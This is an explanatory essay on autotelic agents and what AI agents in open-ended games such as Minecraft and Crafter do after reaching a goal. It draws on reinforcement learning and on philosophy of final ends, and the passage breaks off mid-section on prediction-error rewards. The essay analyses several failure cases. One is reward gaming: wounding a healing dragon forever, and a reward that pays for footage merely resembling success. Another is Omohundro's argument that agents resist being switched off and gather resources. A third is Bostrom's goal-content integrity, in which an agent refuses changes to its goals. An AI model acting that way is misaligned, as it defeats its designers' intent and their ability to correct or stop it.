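# How and why agents set themselves new goals in open-ended environments

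## Goals, rewards and open worlds

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game. Designers usually give an agent one task and measure how well it does. But some worlds offer many tasks, and an agent can finish its assigned one with time and abilities to spare and places left to explore. What it does next depends on how its designers built it. Research on this comes from reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error), robotics and the psychology of play. This research uses the words "goal", "reward" and "exploration", which are easy to confuse.

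### A dragon, a map and things to build

A game might show its closing credits when the player kills a dragon on a distant island. The player can also ignore the dragon, and the game continues after the credits. The map around the island is too large for anyone to walk in full, and the player can dig up materials and turn them into tools, houses and machines.

A player's goals in this game fall into three groups: beating the game, exploring it and trying new things. Beating it is a completion goal, because it has a definite end. Filling in the map and trying untested actions, such as building a house of ice to see whether it melts, are both exploratory goals, because each aims at finding out what the world contains or allows. Filling in the map means going to new places, but a player can try new actions in a familiar one. Game designers call a game an "open world" if the player can go anywhere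 and a "sandbox" if the player can experiment with the game's systems, and a game can be one without being the other.

Minecraft, which has sold over 425 million copies, fits the description closely. Its world consists of blocks that players break and place, and the game generates new terrain as they walk, up to a barrier 30 million blocks from the centre in each direction. The game has no required goals, only an optional list of achievements. Players can defeat a dragon to reach the credits, after which they return to the ordinary world and can keep playing indefinitely.

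*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turned Minecraft into a research world with thousands of tasks for AI agents. A program can check success on 1,581 of them, such as surviving a given number of days. Another 1,560 are "creative" tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, which have no simple test for success. Most of the creative tasks (1,042) came from YouTube tutorials, so they are things that human players had already chosen to do.

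Minecraft is slow to run and hard to score. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional game modelled on it. Each episode (one run of play from a fresh start) takes place in a new world of 64 × 64 cells, and the agent sees only a small area around itself. The agent has 17 actions and must eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies and skeletons. It can unlock 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. The episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

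### Policy, reward and return

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ attaches a number to that move. The agent receives the numbers but has no access to the function that produces them. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes, and learning consists of changing the policy so that the return goes up. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

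$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that step, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a constant above 0 and at most 1. Suppose that killing the dragon, 1,000 steps away, gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the dragon adds about 0.37 to the present return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds about 0.00004, so the agent has almost no incentive to pursue the dragon, even if killing it is the designer's main goal.

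A reward that a designer attaches to success at an assigned task is an extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, for instance from how unfamiliar a place is, and takes no account of any assigned task. (The formulas for intrinsic reward belong with the methods that use them.)

### How a goal differs from a reward

In psychology, a goal is a mental representation of something in the future that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. Colas and colleagues adapt this idea to machines by defining a goal as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. For the dragon, $z_g$ might encode the sentence "the dragon is dead", and $R_g$ might return 1 once the dragon has no health left. A goal-conditioned policy takes the description as an input alongside the state. If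 the description is changed to "there is a bridge over the river", an agent that has learned well will build a bridge using the same policy.

A goal describes a state of affairs, and a reward is a number the agent receives after a step. MineDojo's task format keeps the two separate. A task that a program can check has a goal in English, optional hints, a starting situation, a success test and, optionally, a reward function. Fan and colleagues wrote reward functions for only a few tasks because good ones take a lot of work to write. Creative tasks, such as "build a haunted house", have a goal but neither a success test nor a reward function.

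Rewards can also exist without goals. A simple agent that has learned from the dragon reward may have only a policy that scored well, with no representation of a dead dragon.

When an agent has both a goal and a reward, the behaviour that earns the most reward may not achieve the goal. Imagine that the goal is to kill a dragon that heals, and that the designer gives the agent one point for every wound. The agent then earns the highest return by wounding the dragon forever without killing it. In practice, the mismatch is subtler. To train agents without a handmade reward for each task, Fan and colleagues used a model that had learned from Minecraft videos to score how well the last 16 frames of play match a phrase such as "shear sheep to obtain wool". This reward worked reasonably well, and agents trained with it solved most of the 12 tasks in the experiment. Strictly, though, it rewards them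 for footage that looks like shearing rather than for shearing itself.

Crafter's reward also differs from its benchmark score. The reward counts achievements equally, while the score averages success rates on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, raising the success rate for collecting a diamond from 0% to 1% of episodes counts about thirteen times as much as raising the rate for collecting wood from 90% to 95%. Hafner points out that an agent of limited capacity may earn a high reward by perfecting the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones.

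### Exploring for its own sake, and exploring for the dragon

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal as a step towards something else. The chain of subgoals can be long. In Crafter, collecting a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, which takes wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace takes stone, and collecting stone takes a wooden pickaxe, which the agent makes at the table. An agent whose final goal is the diamond builds the furnace only to make the iron pickaxe.

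Exploration can be a subgoal or a final goal. In Minecraft, players reach the dragon through a portal in an underground stronghold. To find and open the portal, they need an ingredient that comes from creatures in fortresses in the Nether, a hell-like second world. For a player who wants to kill the dragon, exploring the Nether to find a fortress is a subgoal. If that player learns the fortress's coordinates, they can stop searching and walk straight there. A player whose final goal is to know the Nether would still have as much left to see after learning the coordinates.

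The two players may behave identically for hours, and so may artificial agents with different goals. Designers often add an intrinsic reward for novelty or surprise only to help an agent find a rare extrinsic reward. Watching an agent explore therefore reveals little about whether exploring is its goal. Its behavior once the other goal is gone is much better evidence.

### Four ways to exhaust a goal

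Here, an exhausted goal is one that no longer gives an agent any direction. This can happen in four ways.

- The agent has reached it. The dragon is dead and the credits have rolled.
- It is out of reach. Minecraft has a "hardcore" mode in which death is permanent, and a player who dies before reaching the dragon can delete the world or drift through it as a spectator. The dragon is alive, the goal remains unmet, and nothing the spectator does can bring it closer.
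- It pays no more reward. Crafter pays +1 only the first time in an episode that the agent unlocks each achievement, so a second table earns nothing. The only other reward is 0.1 for each health point regained, with the same amount taken off for each point lost. An agent in full health with all 22 achievements can add nothing to its total until a new episode begins.
- It has nothing left to teach. A player who has built the same hut a hundred times gets it right every time and learns nothing from building it again. In technical terms the player's learning progress, the recent change in how well an agent predicts something or achieves a goal, has fallen to zero. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe agents that work up from easy goals to hard ones until they have mastered every skill within their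 reach. For such an agent this is where the supply ends.

One of these can happen without the others. Collecting wood in Crafter earns no reward after the first log, but the agent must keep collecting it to make tools. Minecraft speedrunners, who race to beat the game, have killed the dragon many times and still have plenty to learn about killing it faster. Learning progress can also be zero without mastery. If a lever in the dragon's cave opens a random door each time, nobody can get better at predicting which door it will open.

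### What makes an environment open-ended

An open-ended environment allows far more distinct activities than any one task requires, and it does not specify which of them matter. Minecraft clearly qualifies. Crafter is a more borderline case because its world has only 4,096 cells and a list of achievements defines what counts. Even in Crafter, agents that Hafner trained on the reward alone dug tunnel systems and built bridges and houses.

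Researchers also use "open-ended" for processes, and have tried to be more exact about it. According to Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. Novelty means that a harder item is always still to come:

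$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

Learnability means that having seen more of the past always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because once the viewer has learned that the static is uniform noise, there is nothing more to learn. If the television instead keeps jumping between unrelated channels, it fails on learnability, since the viewer can't use the earlier channels to predict the next. A player's buildings would meet both criteria if each new one surprised a spectator but made sense given the earlier ones. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses the same definition and places current AI systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents.

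Researchers use "open-ended" to describe either the environment or the agent. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, trace the two uses to different fields. Artificial life researchers focused on the environment, asking what conditions let evolution keep producing new forms, while roboticists interested in child development focused on the learner. The paper's own definition requires only that a process keep producing, over an infinite horizon, elements that an observer considers new.

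A literally infinite horizon is hard to achieve in any game on a real computer, and Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. The novelty of its abilities levelled off after about a month of training. The researchers attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. This suggests that the world and the agent each set a limit, so a huge world does little for an agent that cannot learn more from it.

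### Where the word "autotelic" comes from

An autotelic agent generates, selects and practises its own goals. The word joins the Greek *autos* (self) and *telos* (end or goal), and it was in English by 1901, but its scientific career began with the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. He had watched painters at work and noticed that they seemed indifferent to a picture once they had finished it and wanted to start another straight away. If the finished painting was the reward, as the behavioural psychology of the day implied, this made little sense. In 1975 he published a study of chess players, rock climbers, dancers and surgeons, and gave the name "autotelic" to activities that people do for their own sake, in contrast to "exotelic" ones that they do for a reward. His team soon took to saying "flow" instead. The experience was far from universal: only nine of his 30 climbers reported it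 consistently, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *What's in a game?*

Csikszentmihalyi placed flow between boredom, where a task is too easy, and anxiety, where it is too hard. The computer scientist Luc Steels applied this idea to machines in *The Architecture of Flow*, which describes agents that track their own skill, estimate how challenging a situation is, and raise or lower the challenge to match. These agents choose actions based on this balance as well as on how useful the action is for a particular goal. The balance never lasts, because practice raises the agent's skill until the activity becomes boring. The agent must then look for a new challenge, so its search is driven by the fourth kind of exhaustion, in which the agent has nothing left to learn from a goal.

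Other researchers were pursuing ideas similar to Steels's. Around 2000, Juyang Weng and colleagues had called for robots that develop as children do, learning tasks that nobody knew when the program was written. In 2004, Andrew Barto and colleagues brought the psychological concept of intrinsic motivation into reinforcement learning, with agents that build up reusable skills before those skills are needed. Goals became more prominent in this work over the following decade. By 2020, Colas and colleagues had described a merger of developmental robotics with modern reinforcement learning and proposed the term "autotelic" for agents that are both intrinsically motivated and goal-conditioned. The term is still in use, for example in the title of *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

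Csikszentmihalyi used "autotelic" chiefly to describe an activity that is its own reward, and a climber can love climbing without having invented the goal of reaching the top. In AI, the word has come to describe an agent that supplies its own goals, whether or not it enjoys anything. Colas and colleagues count any system that selects its own goals, even from a list that a programmer wrote. They also show that Agent57, an earlier game-playing program whose makers never spoke of goals, becomes autotelic if one counts the mechanism that sets its mix of intrinsic and extrinsic reward as part of the agent. There is a separate dispute about how much motivation the label implies.

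## What an agent has reason to do once its goal is reached

After killing the dragon and watching the credits, the player returns to the ordinary world with a sword, a bag of materials and no instructions. An artificial agent at this point still has its objective, the quantity its designers built it to maximise. Whether any action now serves that objective better than another depends on details that hardly mattered while the dragon was alive.

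### One dragon, several objectives

Suppose the designer sets a reward of 1 for the step in which the dragon dies and 0 for every other step. After that step, every policy has a return of 0. The agent can map the Nether, build a cathedral, stand still or jump into lava, and all four are equally good under the objective. The objective therefore gives the agent no more reason to stop than to do anything else.

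The program still has to output an action at each step. Many agents pick the action with the highest estimated return. The true return is now 0 for every action, but the estimates are rarely exactly 0, so small errors determine which action the agent picks. Designers also often end a training episode at the moment of success. An agent trained this way to kill a dragon has never acted in a world where the dragon is dead, and its behaviour there is a side effect of what it learned elsewhere. It may keep swinging its sword at empty air. More training on the same reward won't correct this, because a learning algorithm can only improve behaviour when some actions bring more reward than others, and here none do. If the agent wandered into the hills, it would look curious, but its objective doesn't favour the hills over the spot where it was standing.

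Now suppose the designer pays 1 for every step on which the dragon is dead. With a discount factor of 0.999, a dragon that stays dead forever is worth

$$1 + 0.999 + 0.999^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.999} = 1000$$

If the dragon can't come back and the reward arrives whatever the agent does, every policy has a return of 1,000, so the agent still has no reason to prefer one over another. A steady reward guides an agent only if its actions can change how much it receives. If the reward stops when the agent dies, a trip into the Nether with a 1% risk of early death lowers the expected return by about 10 units and adds nothing to it, which gives the agent a reason not to explore. Its best policy is to wall up a safe room, grow food and stay inside.

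Minecraft also lets players revive the dragon by placing four crystals around the exit portal. An agent rewarded for every step the dragon stays dead should never do this, but an agent that earns 1 per kill should do it immediately. If each round of reviving and killing takes 1,000 steps, the next kill adds 0.37 to the discounted return, the one after that 0.14, and all future kills together about 0.58. The agent rewarded per kill therefore keeps reviving and killing the dragon for as long as the game runs, and explores only as much of the map as it needs to find materials for crystals.

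### An agent that is never quite certain

So far the agent has known whether the dragon is dead. In a large world it may only have good evidence, and its designer may have built it to maximise the probability that the goal is met. Say it puts that probability at 0.99. Looking at the body does not by itself make a dead dragon any more likely. The look pays because one time in a hundred the dragon is alive, and an agent that finds it alive can finish the job. If checking and, where necessary, fighting again puts things right in 90% of those cases, the probability of success becomes

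$$0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.999$$

The first check gains 0.009 of the goal's value, so it is worth making if it uses resources worth less than that. If the checks fail independently, a second check of the same quality gains 0.0009 and a third 0.00009. If the agent's eyesight is the problem, looking again helps less. When each check uses resources worth 0.00001 of the goal's value, the agent makes three checks and stops, because a fourth would gain only 0.000009.

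Whether an agent has reason to keep checking depends on what it gives up to do so. Before the fight, time spent checking is time lost for fighting. Afterwards, an agent with a single goal has no other use for its time. Unless the designer penalizes it for using steps or materials, it loses nothing by checking and can always raise the probability that it has reached its goal a little more.

"Kill the dragon" can mean that the dragon should stay dead or that it should have died at least once, and only the first meaning can give an agent a reason to guard the result. A wall around the portal or a lock on the crystals may help keep the dragon dead, but guards are useless under the second meaning because nobody can undo the fact that the dragon died.

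In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI could have reason to keep acting after it reaches its goal. He imagined an AI with the final goal of making at least a million paperclips. Bostrom argued that a sensible reasoner never gives zero probability to having failed, so the AI would make more paperclips in case it had miscounted. Asking for exactly a million doesn't fix this, because the AI can recount them and then build more computers to think about how the count might be wrong.

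Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with very different goals will have the same subgoals. His example was a chess-playing robot. It can't play if someone switches it off, and it can play better with more computing power, so without special precautions it will resist being switched off and gather resources. A capable agent that has killed the dragon but still slightly doubts its success has similar reasons to act. It might mine iron, fortify the island and map the surrounding country for threats. To a spectator, it would seem to have taken up several new goals, although all of these activities would still serve the old one. What an agent does after success is therefore good evidence of a new goal only if the activity no longer serves the old one.

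This argument has limits. A small penalty per step ends the checking, as the arithmetic shows, though the designer has to set the penalty correctly. A deadline also helps, because if only the state of the dragon at step 10,000 counts, the agent has nothing to guard at step 10,001. Rounding can also remove the agent's remaining doubt. The usual 64-bit format stores a probability of $1 - 10^{-17}$ as exactly 1, and a neural network's estimates are much less precise. Finally, an agent can do nothing about some doubts, such as whether the whole game is an illusion. Bostrom would reply that a much more capable agent finds ways to act on doubts that a weaker one has to leave alone.

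A more serious problem is that the argument is about agents that maximise. It fits a planner that explicitly calculates probabilities better than a network that has learned which buttons to press when a dragon is in view. Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. Endless guarding therefore follows from one kind of objective, but it is a poor prediction for agents without that objective.

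### Settling for good enough

An agent can also aim for an outcome that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing" in the 1950s, to describe how people and animals choose when they can't work out the best option. A satisficer might accept any plan that makes the dragon's death at least 95% likely. Once the probability is 99%, another check would raise it further, but the agent has no use for the increase.

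The agent has no reason to do anything else either. Mapping the Nether, sleeping and building a fortress around the portal all leave the probability of success above 0.95, so all are acceptable, and its tie-breaking rule picks one. If the rule is to take the plan that requires the least effort, the agent stands still. If the rule is to take the first acceptable plan the search produces, the result depends on the order of the search. Bostrom objected to satisficing on these grounds. The plan that makes success as likely as possible also meets the threshold, and because it is easy to state, a search might produce it first, in which case the satisficer would behave just like the maximiser it was supposed to replace.

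A designer can rule that out by choosing the tie-breaking rule carefully. But "take the cheapest plan" is itself an objective (to minimise cost), and it alone now determines what the agent does. The threshold stops the agent from pursuing the dragon further but doesn't give it anything else to pursue.

### Why success does not produce a successor

None of these agents has acquired a new final goal, and Omohundro gives a reason to expect that they would resist one. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. If it loves books and someone offers to make it love burning them, it refuses, because it can foresee that its future self would burn books, which is terrible by its current goals. Bostrom makes the same argument under the name "goal-content integrity".

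The argument for refusing new goals is weaker once the old goal is reached. If the dragon's death can't be undone and brings no further reward, coming to love cathedrals wouldn't harm the old goal, so the agent has no reason to refuse the new goal or to adopt it. If the agent still doubts that the dragon is dead, or the dragon could return, it should refuse after all, because an agent that cares about cathedrals would guard against the dragon less well. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a taste for revenge to make its threats credible, or one whose goal refers to its own goals. In these cases too, the change serves something the agent already pursues.

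So a new final goal must come from somewhere else. One possible source is a standing motive that remains after success, such as a reward for novelty, or a need like hunger that returns after each meal. Another is a higher-order goal, meaning a goal about goals, such as always having a project under way. Training can also leave an agent with a mere disposition to start new tasks. An agent that has practised thousands of tasks in a row may start another whenever one ends, just as a commuter may drive towards the office on a Sunday out of habit. This disposition explains why the agent starts something new, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to. Several philosophers have argued that people do have a reason to take up new goals.

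### Frankfurt on the use of having ends

The usual view, which Bertrand Russell stated in 1954, is that reason concerns the right means to an end, or goal, and has nothing to do with choosing the end. Schmidtz (2008) opens *Choosing Ends* with Russell's remark and sets out to refute it.

Schmidtz draws on an earlier essay by Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher who wrote a great deal about what it is to care about something. Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, which first appeared in 1992, begins with the familiar picture: a means gets its value from the end it serves, and if that end only serves another, its value is borrowed too. Frankfurt's addition is that a final end can itself be useful, because having one gives a person something to do. His argument runs roughly like this:

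1. People need final ends for their activity to have a direction and for what they do to seem important.
2. Without that, they grow indifferent and bored, and the mind loses its liveliness.
3. People have a deep aversion to being in that state.
4. So they have a reason to have final ends, over and above the value of the things they aim at.

Everyday life supports the third premise. Fok observes in *Boredom* that people choose careers, friends and spouses partly by what will bore them least, and that prisons use monotony as a punishment.

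Schmidtz quotes an example Frankfurt uses to separate the value of an end from its usefulness. Someone can do an enormous amount of good by pressing a button, but Frankfurt thinks a life with only that in it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a lesser good that takes complex and varied work. By this measure, the dragon was a good end because killing it took weeks of mining, brewing and getting lost. Once it is dead, the player may be as glad as ever to have killed it, but the goal no longer gives them anything to do. On Frankfurt's account, that is a reason to want another end.

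That reason may be hard to act on, since people can't start to care about cathedrals just because caring would be good for them. Frankfurt concedes that a person can only ask what to care about if they already care about some things, because otherwise they have nothing to judge the options by. He adds that these initial cares can change. The need for existing cares is a serious obstacle for an agent that cares only about the dragon.

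The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun raises a different objection, that boredom has too many causes for final ends to cure it. Knowt's *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, a set of unsigned study notes on her book, list four circumstances that can lead to boredom: a stalled life, duties one would rather not perform, disappointing activities, and leisure. A person can value a final end highly and still find the daily work for it tedious, as a Minecraft player might when digging out the foundations of a large castle by hand. Frankfurt noticed this too, according to the same notes. A weaker version of his argument still holds, in which final ends help against boredom but do not guarantee relief from it.

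### Schmidtz on choosing an end for a reason

Frankfurt explains why it is good to have final ends, and Schmidtz tries to show that a person can rationally choose one using only ordinary reasoning about means and ends.

His main example is Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to do something. She wants a career, and so she wants the goals that come with one. She settles on surgery, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Her earlier goal, to settle on a career, is what Schmidtz calls a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery: an end that one achieves by coming to have other ends. In premises:

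1. Some people have maieutic ends, such as finding a career or someone to love.
2. Coming to have a suitable final end achieves a maieutic end.
3. It is rational to take effective means to an end one has.
4. The reason for choosing an end can differ from the reason for later pursuing it.
5. So a person can have a good reason to choose an end that they then pursue purely for its own sake.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. A critic will say that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, she also pursues it for that reason, so it isn't a final end. Schmidtz replies that he may have cultivated a love of writing because universities hire people who write, yet he expects to want to write after he retires. Whether someone's motive for pursuing an end can differ from their motive for choosing it is a question of psychology that the definitions don't settle.

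He also distinguishes what a person values from what they have to pursue. He always values his car, but he only has to pursue it when the brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Similarly, Kate can go on valuing the fact that she has a career without having to look for one. She achieved her maieutic end when she chose surgery, and she would pursue it again only if she rejected surgery and longed for something new. A player who has finished the game and wonders what to do with the world is in the position Kate was in before she chose, and deciding to build a cathedral ends the search.

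Schmidtz says all maieutic ends serve an overarching one, finding things to live for, and he offers three models of where this overarching end comes from. In the simplest, people just have it. In the second, the end they just have is survival, and finding things to live for helps them survive because people with something to live for try harder to stay alive. The third also starts with a bare wish to survive, but this wish tends to fade if survival isn't *for* anything, so people look for other ends, and survival then becomes a means to those ends. Schmidtz compares the original wish to a launching pad, which has done its job once the rocket leaves it behind. By then, every end has a reason behind it, including survival.

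He says people feel this push most when staying alive becomes too easy to keep them busy. This describes the late game in Minecraft well. On the first night, a player needs food and shelter and has no time to wonder what it is all for. Once the player has filled a storehouse and killed the dragon, there is little left to do except wonder about that.

A circular chain of reasons might seem to rest on nothing. Schmidtz replies that justifying every link justifies the chain, and that the links depend on factual claims about what keeps people going, which could turn out false. The overarching end of finding things to live for raises a more awkward problem. Unlike the search for a career, this search may never finish, and if Kate is still searching, perhaps she performs surgery only as part of the search. Schmidtz answers that the end can in principle be met, because a person can have so much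 to live for that they should turn down a wonderful new project for lack of time. That seems right about busy people, but the question matters for someone with one project and plenty of free time, and the answer doesn't clearly help there.

Schmidtz also says something about *which* end to choose, though he denies that there is a recipe:

- It should feel important. He means important enough to sustain a life without swallowing it, so coaching a children's football team can give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger.
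- It should suit the person's abilities. Kate also loves the jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her a sense of competence.
- It should be hard, within limits. Nobody would build model ships if a ship took a moment to assemble.
- It should leave the capacity to care about other things intact. Schmidtz worries about the chess grandmaster who is perfectly satisfied but would have nothing left if he tired of chess.

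If several ends qualify and none stands out, Schmidtz thinks it rational to pick one and hope to grow into it. Someone who needs a car does the same when no model is clearly best, because at some point going without a car is worse than choosing a slightly wrong one. An agent could follow this rule after the dragon, but it would need a penalty for having no goal, and a reward given only once includes no such penalty.

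### Millgram on getting bored with the end itself

Frankfurt treats final ends as the cure for boredom. In *On Being Bored Out of Your Mind* (2004), Elijah Millgram replies that people get bored with their final ends too. According to a Calhoun reader's summary on Knowt, people may stay engaged through their capacity to reset their ends when they discover new sources of interest.

For Frankfurt, boredom is a bad state that having ends helps people avoid, while for Millgram it is closer to information about the ends themselves. Suppose a player has decided to build a hundred castles and finds by the thirtieth that they no longer care. If reasoning can only find means to given ends, the boredom is an obstacle, and the rational response is to find a way to keep building. But if boredom can be evidence that the end has stopped being worth the effort, it may be rational to drop the castles. Elpidorou's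 *The bored mind is a guiding mind* defends a similar psychological theory, in which boredom both informs people that their situation is unsatisfactory and moves them to pursue a new goal when the present one stops being attractive or meaningful.

A defender of the means-end picture can reply that people who switch projects are still choosing means to a standing end. They want to be interested, and the hundred castles no longer interest them. Schmidtz would probably accept this, since he lists the desire to avoid boredom among the things that could start his chain. But if the desire to be interested can override any project, then projects seem less like final ends than Frankfurt supposed.

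The new goal may also disappoint, just as the old one did. Landau's *The Paradox of the End* starts from the observation that people pursue goals because they believe reaching them will make life better, and grow happier as they get close, but may not find what they hoped for when they succeed. Schopenhauer's explanation, as *Nietzsche's New Happiness* presents it, was that the things people desire have no value in themselves. On that view, a second dragon is no better than the first. Nietzsche took boredom to reflect a desire for challenging activity, in which case a second dragon that is harder to kill might be exactly what the player needs.

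### Suits on unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the fullest account of why someone who has reached a goal would want a harder one. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In Suits's analysis, a game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and the players accept the rules because the activity would not exist without them.

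Much of what players do after the credits fits this closely. They kill the dragon again without armour, or time themselves doing it. The dragon's death is worth nothing the second time, and players attempt it because the rule against armour makes it harder.

Suits then asks what people would do in a utopia where machines supplied everything they needed. Work would have no point, because nobody would lack its products. He tries to show that science, art and even much of morality would also lose their point, since each exists to meet some lack. A man who wanted to build houses could still build them, but his carpentry would be a game, because he could have a house just by asking. Suits concludes that playing games is the only thing left to do, and therefore the ideal of existence.

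Suits's list of activities that would lose their point once nothing is lacking is too long. Friendship and music don't obviously exist to fix a shortage, and someone who looks at the sea for an hour isn't solving a problem. Suits's character the Grasshopper also fears that if people found out they were only playing games, many would decide that their lives were worthless. Whether they would be right depends on whether difficulty can make an achievement valuable when its result is not. Schmidtz's example of the ship-builders suggests that it can, at least in part, although he notes that they must also find the finished ship beautiful.

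Suits's argument shows how an agent can go on when nothing needs doing, but only if the agent already wants to be doing something. Players accept unnecessary obstacles because they want the activity that the obstacles make possible. An agent whose only goal was to kill the dragon doesn't want that activity for its own sake, so a rule against armour would only give it a less efficient way to get what it already has.

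### Must a mind get bored?

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that a mind could be extremely capable and never get bored. He still values boredom, and lists it with sympathy and consciousness among the few human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value.

The natural objection is that any sensible agent has to try new things, or it will miss better options. Yudkowsky accepts this and argues that it yields something quite unlike human boredom. Suppose a house of wood earns an agent 0.6 points a day. A house of ice has a 10% chance of earning 0.9 and otherwise earns nothing. Trying ice for one day costs 0.51 points on average (0.6 less an expected 0.09), and if it works the agent gains 0.3 on each later day. With $n$ days left after the trial, the experiment is worth making if

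$$0.1 \times 0.3 \times n > 0.51$$

which holds when $n$ is more than 17. So an agent with a thousand days ahead of it tries ice. If the ice melts, it goes back to wood and builds the same wooden house for the remaining time, since the thousandth earns as much as the first. It explored in order to find out what was best, and when it knew, it had no reason to explore further. A human being with the same knowledge would be sick of wooden houses within a week.

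In a large enough world, an agent that explores only to find something better may behave for a long time like one that gets bored. Minecraft's map is too large for anyone to search, so an agent that can always expect to find something better has a reason to keep looking. But it looks only where it expects to gain enough to justify the trip. It won't build a house in a new style just for a change, and it will ignore any valley that offers nothing useful. Human boredom doesn't follow this pattern, and it takes several forms. *Philosophy of Boredom*, by Elpidorou and Ros Velasco, distinguishes among others the *fastidium* of Seneca, the religious boredom called acedia and the ennui of Goethe's Werther. Yudkowsky also points out that people never tire of breathing. It would be surprising if reasoning alone led every possible mind to the human pattern of boredom.

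Frankfurt and Schmidtz can accept nearly all of this. Frankfurt's third premise is about people. Schmidtz presents his models as a possibility for creatures like us, and says the argument "does not get off the ground" for someone with no desire to live, unless some other desire takes its place. A desire for survival, happiness or the avoidance of boredom would be enough. A designer could give an agent something that plays the same role, and the agent would then have a reason to look for new final goals after the dragon, which even perfect reasoning would not provide on its own.

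## Rewards for exploring, and how they run out

A designer who wants an agent to keep exploring after the dragon is dead can give it a second source of reward. Most methods add an intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one at every step:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

Here $r^{e}_t$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^{i}_t$ is the intrinsic reward for exploring, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Once the dragon is dead, $r^{e}_t$ is 0 whatever the agent does, so $r^{i}_t$ alone determines which action is best. Under most formulas, $r^{i}_t$ shrinks as the agent gets to know its world, so the agent still runs out of reward, only later. Under a few formulas $r^{i}_t$ never shrinks, but these can keep an agent in one spot forever.

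### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward depends only on $N(s)$, the number of times the agent has visited a state $s$, including the current visit:

$$r^i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The reward for visiting a place is one divided by the square root of the number of visits, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks by the same rule as the number of observations grows. An agent with this reward heads for the places it has visited least, and as those become familiar it moves on to others.

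The reward never reaches zero, so the total keeps growing, from about 18.6 after 100 visits to one place to about 199 after 10,000. But the differences that guide the agent become tiny. If it has visited one valley 2,500 times and another 10,000 times, the next visit earns about 0.02 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Almost any other reward, such as one for eating, would outweigh that difference.

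Counting also fails in a large world, because an agent that sees through a camera almost never gets exactly the same picture twice. Every count would then stay at 1. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with a "pseudo-count". Their agent has a model that assigns a probability to each picture, based on the pictures so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a picture before the agent sees it and $\rho'$ the probability after the model has learned from it once. The pseudo-count is

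$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 2% to a view of a snowy hill, and seeing the view once more raises the probability to 2.97%. The formula gives a pseudo-count of 2, even if the agent has never seen that exact hill, because it has seen similar ones. If another look hardly changes the probability, the pseudo-count is high and the reward is low.

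Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely scores points. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. With the bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. A completely new picture earned a bonus of 0.5, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earned 0.005.

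### Prediction errors and the noisy TV

An agent can also earn reward for being surprised. It learns a model $f$ that predicts what it will see after each action, and its reward is the squared error of the prediction:

$$r^i = \lVert f(s, a) - \phi(s') \rVert^2$$

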